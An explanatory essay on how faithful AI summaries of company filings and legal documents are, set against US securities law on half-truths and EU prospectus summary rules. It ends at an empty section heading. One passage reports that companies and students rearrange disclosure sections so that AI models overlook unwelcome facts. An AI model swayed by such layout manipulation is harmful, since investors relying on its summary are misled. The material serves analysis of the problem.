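# Faithfulness standards for AI summaries of authoritative documents

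## What makes a summary faithful to its source

A faithfulness standard is a rule or test for deciding whether a summary agrees with its source. Such standards have become important because large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can summarise a company filing, court judgment, clinical trial report or patient record in seconds, and many people read the summary instead of the document. These models write new sentences, which can be fluent but misstate the document, and a reader who never opens the document is unlikely to notice.

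A document is authoritative when people treat it as the record of a matter and somebody answers for what it contains. A judge signs a judgment. A company's officers certify its Form 10-Q, the quarterly report that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Peters and Winters (2026), in *What Investors Tell Us About Quarterly Reporting*, surveyed investment analysts and portfolio managers who hold CFA Institute's professional charter, and more than 2,500 replied. Fewer than 10% would give up the 10-Q and rely on the company's earnings press release, and 77% stressed what the formal report adds, such as its fixed structure, the auditor's involvement, management's certification and greater legal accountability. Only about 5% of those invited replied, and people who care about quarterly reports were probably more likely to reply, so the survey may overstate support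 for the 10-Q, but the reasons they gave still explain well what makes a document authoritative.

Normally no auditor reviews an AI summary of a filing and no officer certifies it, yet readers may give it some of the trust they give the filing. An error in it therefore matters more than one in casual text, such as a chatbot's description of a film plot. For example, a clinician who asks for a summary to avoid reading a patient record may act on a dose that the summary got wrong.

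### Who reads filings through AI

The best evidence on use comes from finance. In May 2026 the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the auditors of US public companies, surveyed 100 institutional investors with at least $500 million under management. Of these, 68% reported using AI extensively or moderately in investment research (CAQ, *How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process*, 2026). *How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures* (Dunshee, 2026) gives the breakdown for annual and quarterly filings: 16% use AI on them all the time, 25% often, 33% occasionally, 13% rarely and 14% never. More than half (58%) have AI summarise key sections such as the risk factors.

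CAQ's conclusion that AI is becoming the first "set of eyes" on many corporate disclosures goes a little beyond the figures. Regular users of AI on filings are 41% of the sample, and how often they use it does not show whether they also read the filing. Most of them also do not trust the output outright. Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions*, a law firm's digest of the same survey, reports that 33% mostly or completely trust what their tools produce, while 54% trust it but verify.

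Trading data support the same conclusion without relying on investors' self-reports. Singapore Management University describes a study by its accounting professor Cheng Qiang and two co-authors, who found that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023. The drop was larger for companies with fresh corporate news, but data from the outages cannot show what the missing traders would have asked.

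The evidence on private investors is thinner. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) surveyed 2,175 of them and found that 47% had used generative AI for financial information, most often for market data and news. Of those users, 41% did so rarely. YouGov asked a narrower question and found that 14% of Americans who manage their own investments, and 25% of the youngest adult generation, use AI tools to learn about investment products or strategies. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.7 million stock-related queries to a Chinese AI platform. Queries rose around company disclosures, but the rise largely tracked media coverage, so private investors may be asking more about the news than about the filings.

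Some companies already draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students practice this by rearranging the sections of a disclosure without rewriting them, because some models are less likely to look at the middle of a long document. Errors in a summary are therefore not always accidental, and may benefit whoever wrote the source.

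Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev withdrew their 2023 paper *Bloated Disclosures* in October 2025, after one of them tried to replicate key results and could not. The paper had reported that ChatGPT's summaries of corporate disclosures explained stock market reactions better than the originals did, a finding often cited as reassurance about AI summaries of authoritative documents.

### One filing, five summaries

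In an invented filing, a company reports that revenue rose 12%, from $400 million to $448 million. Nine percentage points of the rise came from a contract that has ended and will not be renewed. The dividend is $0.20 a share. Here are five summaries an AI model might write.

| Summary | Relation to the invented filing |
|---|---|
| "Revenue rose 21%." | Contradiction |
| "Revenue rose 12% on strong demand in Asia." | Unsupported claim about Asia |
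| "Revenue rose 12%." | True, but the qualifier is missing |
| "The dividend is $0.20." | True, and silent on revenue |
| "Revenue rose 12%, but nine points of that came from a contract that has ended and will not be renewed." | True, with its qualifier |

The contract accounts for $36 million of the $48 million in revenue growth, or nine points on a base of $400 million. Assuming it brought in nothing the year before, revenue without it rose from $400 million to $412 million, or 3%. The company also starts the next year without that $36 million. If the rest of the business holds steady, revenue will fall by about 8%, which a reader told only that "revenue rose 12%" would not expect.

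A *claim* is one statement in a summary that someone can check on its own against the source. The sentence about Asia contains two claims, that revenue rose 12% and that Asian demand drove the rise, and the source supports only the first. Claim checkers, the programs and AI models that judge whether a source supports each claim, usually start by splitting sentences this way.

A *contradiction* is a claim that the source shows to be false. The 21% figure is a contradiction, and a model could easily produce it by adding the nine points to the twelve. An *unsupported claim* is one that the source neither states nor implies, whether or not it is true. If a summary reported that revenue grew by $48 million, a number that appears nowhere in the filing, the claim would still be fully supported because it follows from the two totals.

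A *qualifier* is a caveat, comparison, condition or limit that a reader needs to interpret a statement correctly. The ended contract is the qualifier on the 12%. *Faithfulness* is agreement between a summary and its source. People disagree about whether a summary that drops a qualifier can still count as faithful.

### Faithful to the source, or true

Much of the research literature instead uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues asked trained annotators to mark unsupported text, or "hallucinations", in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They called a hallucination intrinsic if the model had misused material from the article, and extrinsic if it had added something the article did not contain. Later usage has shifted. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*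 (2025) defines an intrinsic hallucination more narrowly, as one that contradicts the source. One system in the 2020 study described the politician Zac Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues counted this as intrinsic because the words came from the article, although their complaint was only that the article did not confirm the claim. The terms "contradiction" and "unsupported claim" avoid this confusion because they describe only how a claim relates to the source, not where the model found its words.

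Faithfulness also differs from factuality, which is truth about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary in which the regulator rejected it is unfaithful. That summary is also false, but a summary can have one fault without the other. Suppose demand in Asia really was strong for the invented company, and its chief executive said so on a call with analysts. The claim about Asia would then be true but still unsupported by the filing. Or suppose the company later discovers an accounting error and corrects its revenue to $430 million, a rise of 7.5%. A summary that gave the rise as 12% would match the original filing but be factually wrong.

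Maynez and colleagues thought a summary could add information from outside its source if the result was factual, though they acknowledged that researchers had no consensus on this. In their example, a model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 when the article gave no year. *HALoGEN* (2025), a later study of hallucination, counts unfaithful statements in a summary as hallucinated even when they are correct.

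For authoritative documents, the strict view seems better. Maynez and colleagues themselves found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, but they tested systems from 2020, and current models contain much more factual knowledge. A better argument is that someone who asks what a filing contains wants to be able to hold the company to it, and the company isn't answerable for a remark about Asia that a model supplied from memory, even if the remark is accurate.

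The drawback of strict faithfulness is that a summary repeats its source's mistakes. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers who compared summaries of medical literature thought it important not to carry forward wrong information from a source. A doctor deciding on a treatment would surely agree. A summary can stay faithful and still avoid passing on errors if it reports what is in the source and marks any correction as coming from elsewhere. If the model corrects the source without marking the change, the reader will have a false belief about the source, and anyone who checks the summary against it will find an apparent error.

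### What a summary leaves out

All summaries omit things, so an omission is a fault only if the missing content belonged in the summary. *OmitEHR* (2026), a paper on AI-written summaries of hospital stays, separately assesses whether a sentence in the patient's record is salient, meaning that it belongs in the summary, and whether the summary covers it. It scores coverage as 0 (absent), 1 (indirectly reflected) or 2 (directly stated). Salience is harder to judge. The method estimates it as the probability that a clinician would include the content, learned from past summaries by clinicians. This gives the word "important" a definite meaning, but the method will tend to treat anything clinicians routinely left out as unimportant.

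A summary can omit a qualifier that is part of a claim or one that is separate from it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes "omission of qualifiers" in its instructions for writing passages that induce particular errors in summaries. In its example, a company that "may acquire" another in the source "will acquire" it in the summary. The source doesn't support the changed claim, and a claim-by-claim comparison can catch the error. The ended contract, however, is separate from the claim about revenue, so "revenue rose 12%" is still accurate if the summary leaves the contract out.

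A summary can mislead even when it copies the source word for word. "Revenue rose 12%" could itself be a sentence from the filing. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) studied 16 systems that build summaries only from extracts of the source. People who checked 1,600 of the systems' news summaries found at least one problem in 30.3% of them. One summary placed a fragment about more than 200 climbers having died next to a fragment about cleaning up the trash on Mount Everest, which made it seem that the climbers had died collecting litter. The 30.3% includes the 4.9% of summaries that misled readers without this kind of faulty connection, for instance through a biased selection of facts. The systems are old, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for current models, but any summariser can mislead with text copied exactly from the source.

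Current models lose this kind of content. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, sorted the facts in quarterly filings by their role and found that caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the source but only 9% of the summary. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, inserted one risk disclosure, such as a settlement payment, into the filings of twelve US companies and measured how much it changed an AI model's investment judgment. When the model read a short filing directly, the disclosure raised its probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. When the workflow first split the filing into chunks and made notes on each, the effect disappeared even for a filing of about 1,500 words, because the notes omitted the disclosure. The same model could find the disclosure for all twelve companies when asked about it directly, even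 in filings about sixty times as long, so a model that can find a fact may still leave it out of a summary.

The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has separate questions for unsupported claims, contradictions and the omission of a critical qualifying condition. US securities law also distinguishes half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out, from pure omissions, which are silence. "Revenue rose 12%" resembles a half-truth, and "the dividend is $0.20" resembles a pure omission. Silence may not be harmless in a summary, though, because people take a summary as an account of the whole document. A reader who learns only about the dividend may well assume that nothing else in the filing mattered.

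The obvious measures do not distinguish these two summaries. Both score perfectly on support, since every claim in them is true to the filing. They also score the same on *coverage*, the share of the source's important content that a summary keeps. If the three important facts are the revenue rise, the ended contract and the dividend, each summary keeps one and scores a third.

Anyone setting a standard for AI summaries therefore has to decide which of these failures to forbid and work out which can be measured. The decision to forbid is easy for contradictions, but harder for true but unsupported additions, missing qualifiers and omissions. Checking a claim requires only the claim and the source, while finding an omission also requires judging what the summary should have contained.

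## Half-truths in US securities law: Macquarie v. Moab

US securities law has long dealt with statements that are accurate but still deceive, mainly through Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942 to combat fraud in the buying and selling of securities. Under paragraph (b) of the rule, investors can sue over a half-truth but not over a pure omission. The Supreme Court settled that point unanimously in April 2024 in Macquarie v. Moab, a case about fuel oil. The usual defendants are companies and their executives, but the same distinction matters to anyone who condenses a document for someone else.

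### What Rule 10b-5(b) and Section 11 forbid

Rule 10b-5(b) forbids untrue statements of material fact. It also forbids omitting a material fact "necessary in order to make the statements made" not misleading in the circumstances. The ban on omissions applies only when the missing fact makes something the speaker said misleading, not when a company has said nothing on the subject.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers a narrower set of documents, the registration statements that companies file when they offer securities to the public. It forbids falsehoods and half-truths in nearly the same words, and also forbids omitting a material fact "required to be stated therein". A company that leaves a mandatory disclosure out of a registration statement can therefore be liable even if the omission made nothing else in the document misleading.

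| | Rule 10b-5(b) | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Statements connected with buying or selling securities | Registration statements |
| False statement | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Half-truth | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Pure omission | Not covered | Forbidden if the law required the fact |
| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | No intent needed; directors and underwriters can plead reasonable care |

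How much a company must disclose before a public offering is still in dispute. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case from the stockbroking app Robinhood, according to Law360's *Justices To Hear Robinhood Suit On Pre-IPO Financial Data*. The case concerns whether investors can sue when a company going public withholds unfavourable figures that are not yet ready for publication.

### When a missing fact is material

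Neither provision requires a company to disclose everything an investor would like to know. The missing fact must be material, as defined in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about a shareholder vote. The Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Court also described a material fact as one that a reasonable investor would probably have thought significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied the same test to Rule 10b-5, in a case where a company had denied being in merger talks while it was holding them.

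Under the "total mix" standard, a fact's importance depends on what other information the investor has. Losing one customer may be trivial for a company with thousands but decisive for one with three. If newspapers have already reported the loss, repeating it adds little.

Merger talks often fail, so *Basic* also set out a test for events that may never happen. The test weighs the probability of the event against its magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole. A one-in-ten chance of losing half of all revenue is an expected loss of 5%, and most investors would want to know about it. Losing a customer worth 0.1% of revenue is almost certainly immaterial, even if the chance of it is 90%. Courts do not literally multiply the two numbers, but the comparison shows why a low probability alone does not justify leaving a risk out.

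Courts have been wary of replacing this judgment with a single measurement. On September 30, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit abandoned its nearly 30-year-old rule that a false statement is conclusively immaterial if the share price returns to its earlier level after the truth comes out (InvestmentNews, *Third Circuit scraps 30-year stock-price test in securities fraud case*, 2026). But a price can recover for reasons unrelated to the false statement. Grading summaries by a single proxy for importance, such as the market's reaction to each fact, would have the same problem.

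### The fuel oil that Macquarie left out

Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation owned a subsidiary, International-Matex Tank Terminals, that stored petroleum, chemicals and other liquids in bulk. One of them was No. 6 fuel oil, a refining by-product that ships burned. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted IMO 2020, a regulation that cut the permitted sulphur content of ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%, according to the law firm Cadwalader's note on the case, *Second Circuit Confirms that Item 303 Disclosure Violations May Support Section 10(b)* (2023). No. 6 fuel oil typically contains close to 3% sulphur, which was within the old limit but is about six times the new one.

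Macquarie did not discuss IMO 2020 in its public offering documents. Moab Partners, the investor that led the lawsuit, alleged that No. 6 fuel oil took up more than 40% of the subsidiary's storage capacity, according to the legal publisher CCH. Moab's lawyers at Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann write in their case history, *City of Riviera Beach General Employees Retirement System v Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation*, that the company had named only broad categories of stored goods, such as chemicals and refined petroleum products. If so, an investor who had read about IMO 2020 in the press still could not have worked out what it meant for Macquarie.

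In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining. In the same announcement it reported earnings below analysts' forecasts and a 31% dividend cut. Its shares fell 41% in a day, from $63.62 to $37.41. That fall reflects all the bad news together, though Macquarie blamed its poor results on falling demand for heavy oils.

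Moab relied mainly on Item 303 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, which governs Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), the part of a periodic report in which executives explain the results. Item 303 requires them to describe known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. A district court dismissed the suit in 2021, and the Second Circuit appeals court revived it in 2022.

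In *City of Riviera Beach General Employees Retirement System v. Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation* (2022), the Second Circuit held that the Item 303 breach could by itself support a fraud claim. Even if managers could not be sure that IMO 2020 would take effect, they had to assess its consequences on the assumption that it would, and disclose them unless a material effect was not reasonably likely. The court ruled separately on the half-truths, holding that once Macquarie chose to speak about its customers, it had to include the material facts that investors needed to judge the risks. Macquarie's general warnings about "changes in government regulations" did not cure the omission, because they did not reveal how exposed the business was.

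Only the reasoning on Item 303 went to the Supreme Court, which rejected it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Court held that a failure to disclose what Item 303 requires can support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b) only if the omission makes an affirmative statement misleading. Justice Sotomayor defined a pure omission as saying nothing in circumstances that do not give "any particular meaning to that silence". The simplest case is a company that files no MD&A at all. In a half-truth, the speaker has said something, as when a seller of land mentions that two new roads may be built nearby but not that a third might cut through the property. Sotomayor illustrated the difference by comparing a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert.

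The Supreme Court reasoned that because Rule 10b-5(b) refers to "statements made", a court must identify an assertion before asking what would have kept it from misleading. It also reasoned that Congress knew how to impose liability for leaving out a required fact, because it had done so in Section 11, and neither Rule 10b-5(b) nor the statute behind it contains similar language. The Court added that the SEC can still enforce Item 303, and that investors can still sue when a breach of it produces a half-truth.

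In a footnote, the justices left open what counts as "statements made", when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, and whether paragraphs (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5, which cover fraudulent schemes and practices, reach pure omissions. In October 2024 the Second Circuit's *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. MacQuarie* (2024) accordingly dismissed the pure-omission claims under paragraph (b) but let the half-truth and Section 11 claims go ahead. Moab then amended its complaint to identify which statements the omissions had made misleading. The defendants moved to dismiss again in January 2025, and the undated history by Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann lists those motions as pending. All these rulings assumed that Moab's allegations were true, so they do not establish that Macquarie deceived anyone.

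### How a sincere opinion can mislead

The Supreme Court had already given some guidance on half-truths in *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case. Omnicare, a pharmacy services company, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with federal and state law. The government later sued the company over its practices, and investors then brought their own claim. *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure* (Donald Langevoort, 2025) describes the investors' claim as part of a wider critique of the Court's disclosure cases.

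The investors argued that Omnicare's managers had left out concerns among the company's own lawyers about the legal risk, not that the managers had lied about what they believed. The Court accepted that such a claim could succeed, because investors assume that a company's opinion on a legal question has some reasonable basis. In the Court's example, a company states that it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere, but the statement still misleads the investor about the basis for it.

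A company still does not have to list every fact that cuts against its opinion. Reasonable investors know that people form opinions by weighing conflicting evidence, and they read an opinion together with the hedges around it. The Court sent the case back for a closer look at what Omnicare knew, and warned that pleading such a claim is "no small task". Langevoort agrees with the decision but objects to that warning because it makes half-truth liability seem more unusual than it should be.

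Filings contain many statements of belief, so *Omnicare* bears on summaries. Suppose a company writes "we believe we comply with the law" in a filing and discloses two paragraphs later that a regulator has opened an investigation. A summary that reports only the belief attributes it correctly and may even quote it exactly. A claim checker would mark the claim as supported, but a reader would think the company's legal position was safer than the filing indicated.

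### Whether a list implies that it is complete

*Omnicare* looked at what a reader infers from a single sentence. Langevoort, who teaches securities law at Georgetown University, applies similar reasoning to a whole section of a filing and concludes that Macquarie's silence was a kind of half-truth after all. The argument begins with the seller of land, who misleads the buyer because a list of two roads implies that there is no third. If a company's MD&A fully describes two threats to the business but omits a third that is just as serious, investors will likewise infer that there is no third threat, and they have less chance of discovering it than the buyer has of finding out about a road. The "statement made" is then the MD&A as a whole, and the missing threat is the fact needed to keep it from misleading them.

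Langevoort supports this with the idea, from the philosophy of language, that listeners expect cooperation from a speaker who has no apparent reason to take advantage of them. If a stranger asks the way to a restaurant and a local gives accurate directions without mentioning that it has closed, the stranger has a fair complaint. Companies do have reasons to hide bad news, but Langevoort thinks the law should still presume cooperation when they report to investors. The law's purpose is to protect investors, who often have no practical way to check that a disclosure is complete.

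The Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument. Moab and the US government had argued that reasonable investors know Item 303 requires companies to disclose all known trends, so they will take silence to mean there are none. The justices replied that accepting this would remove the words "statements made" from the rule and turn a ban on fraud into a general duty of disclosure. It would also make Section 11's extra clause pointless, since every omission of a required fact would already be a half-truth.

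Langevoort's version answers part of that reply, because it relies on what the company wrote and does not make every breach fraudulent. Langevoort concedes that a company that openly refused to answer Item 303, or filed no report at all, would break the law without deceiving anyone, because investors would know that something was missing. But companies rarely refuse openly, so in practice nearly every breach would still become a half-truth, and the point about Section 11 still mostly holds.

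The best answer to it is that SEC staff drafted Rule 10b-5 in a hurry and modeled it on a different section of the 1933 Act, decades before anything like the MD&A existed, so they probably did not leave out Section 11's clause as a matter of policy. Even so, a court has to apply the words the SEC adopted, and the Court's reading fits those words more easily. Langevoort's reading remains legally possible only because the footnote left open what counts as "statements made".

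Langevoort's reading nevertheless seems the better model for AI summaries. The objection about Section 11 concerns how two legal provisions fit together, and a standard for summaries has no second provision to fit with. A stricter standard also would not expose anyone to a class action merely because a summary failed it. More importantly, the Court defines a pure omission as silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning, and a request to summarise a filing does give silence a meaning. The person asking has left the summariser to decide what matters, so silence on a subject implies that the subject did not matter.

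A summary implies a weaker claim than Langevoort's, however. An MD&A is supposed to contain every known trend that meets the test, while nobody expects a one-page summary of a long filing to contain every risk. Readers can reasonably infer that the summary has not left out anything more important than what it kept, or anything that would change their overall view. The standard therefore depends heavily on materiality, and people will disagree about which facts are material. A rule that permitted every omission, or one that forbade any, would be easier to apply, but neither would suit a summary.

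Whether an omission misleads also depends on the request. If someone asks only for the dividend, "$0.20" is a complete answer, and silence about revenue is a pure omission in the Court's sense. A summary could similarly limit what its silence implies by stating that it covers only the financial tables, just as a company that openly declines to answer does not deceive. A standing notice that "AI may omit important information" would do much less, because it appears on every summary and doesn't help readers identify which ones omit something important. When the Second Circuit held Macquarie's warnings inadequate, it relied on an earlier decision that a generic warning is not enough when undisclosed facts would substantially change an investor's view of the odds.

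### How closely the missing fact must fit

Several appeals courts have since ruled on the limits of half-truth claims, mostly in favour of companies. The Sixth Circuit gave the fullest answer in January 2026, in a case that resembles the invented filing. Alliance Data Systems was turning its loyalty-card business into a separate company, Loyalty Ventures. Sobeys, a Canadian grocer, was the second-largest client of its main rewards programme. In early 2021 Sobeys gave notice that it intended to leave by the end of 2022. It then agreed to delay the date from which it could leave early, in return for a 50% cut in its annual contract fee. That October, Loyalty Ventures filed a registration statement that named Sobeys among the large businesses with which it had "deep, long-standing relationships". When Loyalty Ventures disclosed in June 2022 that Sobeys was leaving, its shares fell 45% in a day,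 and within a year it was bankrupt.

Judge Readler (2026), in *Newtyn Partners, LP v. Alliance Data Sys. Corp.*, affirmed the dismissal of the investors' suit. The descriptions of the client relationships were puffery, the legal term for vague optimism that no reasonable investor relies on. The registration statement also contained warnings that losing any of the rewards programme's ten largest clients could significantly reduce revenue. The result is still uncomfortable, because a reader who saw Sobeys named as a long-standing partner would be unlikely to guess that it had already given notice that it intended to leave.

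The court also held that a statement cannot mislead when its words and the missing facts are at different "levels of generality", and that the two must have a "reasonably close fit". Katten's *Half-Truths* (2026), a law firm's commentary that welcomes the ruling, traces the issue to the oral argument in *Macquarie*. Macquarie's lawyer argued that a missing fact must match the statement in both subject and specificity. Moab's lawyer argued that a shared subject, broadly defined, was enough. The Supreme Court did not choose between them, and the Sixth Circuit adopted a position close to Macquarie's.

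Other rulings have also favored defendants. In May 2026 the Second Circuit held that a company's risk disclosures are not misleading simply because part of the risk later came true, as MoFo's *Sec Lit IQ* (2026) reports. In August the First Circuit refused to treat a drug company's literally true statements about its clinical trials as half-truths, according to A&O Shearman's *First Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Putative Class Action Against Pharmaceutical Company* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Moab Decision Is Securities Fraud Defendants' Surprising Boon* (2025) had already argued that *Macquarie* was helping defendants far more widely than commentators first expected. An important exception is the Ninth Circuit's 2023 decision against Facebook. The company had described improper access to user data as something that might happen, and investors alleged that it knew this had already happened.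 The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 and then dismissed it without a ruling.

The "close fit" test is easy to apply to "revenue rose 12%" in the invented filing, because that statement and the ended contract's share of the growth are both specific figures about the same revenue. The contract has definitely ended, so only the magnitude of the loss needs weighing, not its probability. A reasonable investor would almost certainly consider the loss of three-quarters of the growth important, so a company that published the 12% figure without mentioning the contract anywhere would be telling a material half-truth even under the Sixth Circuit's narrow test.

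Suppose instead that the summary describes "a strong year built on lasting customer relationships". After *Newtyn*, a court would probably call that puffery, and a claim checker might not work well on it because it contains so little to check. But the exemption for puffery assumes that investors discount managers' optimism because they expect managers to praise their own business. An AI model has no obvious stake in the company, so readers have less reason to discount its praise. A standard for summaries should therefore be stricter than the law here, and treat a vague favourable description as misleading if the filing contains specific facts that undercut it.

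There is a similar reason not to copy the "close fit" test as a whole. Courts apply it in lawsuits where a 1995 statute requires investors to identify each misleading statement and explain why it misled. A narrow test protects companies from expensive claims built on loosely related facts. Someone evaluating a summary does not need that protection and can ask directly whether the missing fact would change how a reader understands what the summary includes.

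### Why the rule seldom reaches an AI provider

The statute behind Rule 10b-5 applies to "any person", so in principle an AI company could violate the rule, but a private investor would have to prove much more than a misleading summary. Judge Readler of the Sixth Circuit lists the elements: a misstatement or omission of a material fact, in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, made with scienter, on which the investor justifiably relied and which caused the loss. Scienter means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness.

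The investor must also show who made the statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker is whoever has ultimate authority over a statement, including its content and whether to communicate it. An investment adviser that helped prepare a mutual fund's prospectuses was therefore not their maker, much as a speechwriter is not the person who gives the speech. If a stockbroker publishes AI-written summaries under its own name, the broker is probably the maker and the company that built the model resembles the speechwriter. The answer is less clear when a chatbot writes a summary at a user's request, because nobody at the AI company has seen the text or decided to send it. *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) extended liability under the rule's other paragraphs to people who knowingly spread another person's false statement, but only if they intend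 to defraud.

Intent is probably the hardest element to prove. According to the Second Circuit, investors usually show recklessness by alleging that defendants knew facts, or had access to information, that contradicted their public statements. When an AI model leaves a qualifier out of its summary of a filing, the qualifier was in its input, which looks like access to contradictory information. But courts generally look for a person's state of mind, and no employee of the AI company is likely to have read that filing or noticed the omission. The case would be stronger against a provider whose own tests showed that its product regularly dropped important qualifiers, but who still sold it to investors as a complete substitute for reading filings.

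Even then, the summary must be connected to a trade. Since *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), only people who bought or sold securities can bring a private suit under the rule, so anyone whom a misleading summary persuaded to keep their shares cannot. A defendant can also argue that, because the filing is public, the missing fact was already part of the total mix of information and an investor was not justified in relying on the summary alone. Plaintiffs suing over false AI summaries have more often claimed defamation, and summaries inside prospectuses have their own liability rules.

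These obstacles concern who should pay for an investor's loss, and most of them don't belong in a test of the summary itself. A reader who learns only that revenue rose 12% gets the same wrong impression whether the writer hid the contract or a model dropped it by chance. The "total mix" also needs adjusting. In court it can include everything publicly available, but for someone who reads a summary instead of the filing, it may contain little more than the summary. A summary may therefore need to include a fact from the filing even if that fact would be immaterial in a lawsuit.

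## Legal rules for official summaries in the EU and the US

Rule 10b-5 treats a summary like any other statement. Other EU and US rules address summaries directly and allow a short document to precede a long one under certain conditions. Lawmakers wrote these rules for human authors but had to decide how much a summary may leave to the full document, a question that AI summaries also raise.

### What an EU prospectus summary must contain

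A company that offers shares or bonds to the public in the EU must normally publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks and the terms of the offer. *Regulation (EU) 2017/1129* (2017), or the Prospectus Regulation, limits a share prospectus to 300 sides of A4 paper and its summary to seven. The summary can be longer in a few cases, such as by one page for each guarantor. Bonds that only professional investors can trade, or that come in units of at least €100,000, need no summary, so the requirement mainly benefits ordinary investors.

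Article 7 of the current text, consolidated in June 2026, prescribes four sections in this order:

1. an introduction, with warnings;
2. the issuer: what it does, who owns, runs and audits it, its key financial figures and its main risks;
3. the securities: the rights they carry, their rank if the issuer becomes insolvent, the dividend policy and their main risks;
4. the offer: its timetable and costs, how far it dilutes existing shareholders, the use of the money and the most material conflicts of interest.

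The Listing Act, a 2024 package of amendments, introduced the fixed order. Many of its provisions did not apply until 5 June 2026, according to Linklaters' *ESMA Final Report on amendments to EU Prospectus regime* (2025). A fixed order makes it harder for an issuer to put bad news where readers or AI models are most likely to miss it.

If the summary gives figures for part of a year, it must also give figures for the same period a year earlier. It must briefly describe any qualifications in the audit report, meaning points on which the auditor did not fully approve the accounts. Lee and colleagues found that AI summaries of quarterly filings tend to omit such comparisons and caveats.

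The summary must also describe the most material risks specific to the issuer and the securities, up to 15 in all. Issuers assess materiality by a risk's probability and the expected size of the harm, much as in *Basic v. Levinson*, and may not include generic risks in the prospectus that serve only as disclaimers. The invented company's ended contract would rank high, but the issuer could put it among the risks, a page or more after the 12% figure. The only safeguard against this is a general duty to make the summary "accurate, fair and clear", not misleading, and consistent with the rest of the prospectus.

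To meet these requirements, the issuer must put all the key information in the summary itself, because Article 7 forbids cross-references from the summary to other parts of the prospectus. Yet in the first two warnings, the issuer must tell investors to read the summary as an introduction and to base any decision on the prospectus as a whole.

A national regulator must approve the prospectus. It checks that the information is complete, consistent and comprehensible, but not that it is accurate. For the summary, this is closer to checking faithfulness than truth.

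Offers below €12 million a year, or €5 million in countries that choose the lower threshold, can go ahead without a prospectus. A country may then ask for a document with roughly the contents of a prospectus summary, but the reader has no full prospectus to consult.

### When a faulty summary creates liability

Article 11 requires a prospectus to name those responsible for it, who may be the issuer or its governing bodies, the offeror, the person seeking admission to trading or the guarantor. They must declare that, to the best of their knowledge, the information matches the facts and the prospectus "makes no omission likely to affect its import". Each country must apply its civil liability law to them.

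The summary gets special protection. Nobody is liable solely on the basis of the summary unless one of two conditions holds:

- when "read together" with the rest of the prospectus, the summary is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent; or
- even with the rest of the prospectus beside it, the summary lacks key information that would help investors decide whether to invest.

If an investor shows one of these faults, the exemption no longer applies, but the investor must still prove whatever national law requires, such as a loss that the fault caused. The exemption does not cover complaints about the full prospectus.

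Suppose the sample summaries of the invented filing appeared in a prospectus. The issuer could be liable for "Revenue rose 21%", which is inaccurate and inconsistent with the rest of the prospectus. The claim about strong demand in Asia is inaccurate if demand was weak. If demand was strong, the issuer is probably not liable, because the claim doesn't conflict with the prospectus, even though the prospectus doesn't support it. EU law is more lenient here than a strict faithfulness standard. That makes sense when the same company writes and answers for both the summary and the source, which is not the case when an AI model adds a true fact from memory.

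"Revenue rose 12%" is a harder case. Suppose the issuer discloses on page 140 of the prospectus that the contract has ended, but leaves this out of the summary. On one reading of "read together", the disclosure corrects the summary, because nobody who read both passages would be misled. But the phrase could also mean that the two should be compared, and the comparison shows that the summary gives a false impression. The condition about key information fits the first reading better, since it seems to concern what the summary and the prospectus provide jointly. The word "inconsistent" favors the second, because only a comparison can reveal an inconsistency.

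The second reading seems better overall. If the rest of the prospectus could cure any omission, an issuer could leave everything important out of the summary without risking a lawsuit, despite the long list in Article 7. On the second reading, a summary that gave only the dividend would also fail, because key financial figures are on the list. EU law would then forbid a pure omission when the law required the missing fact, as Section 11 does in the US.

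### How European countries apply the rule

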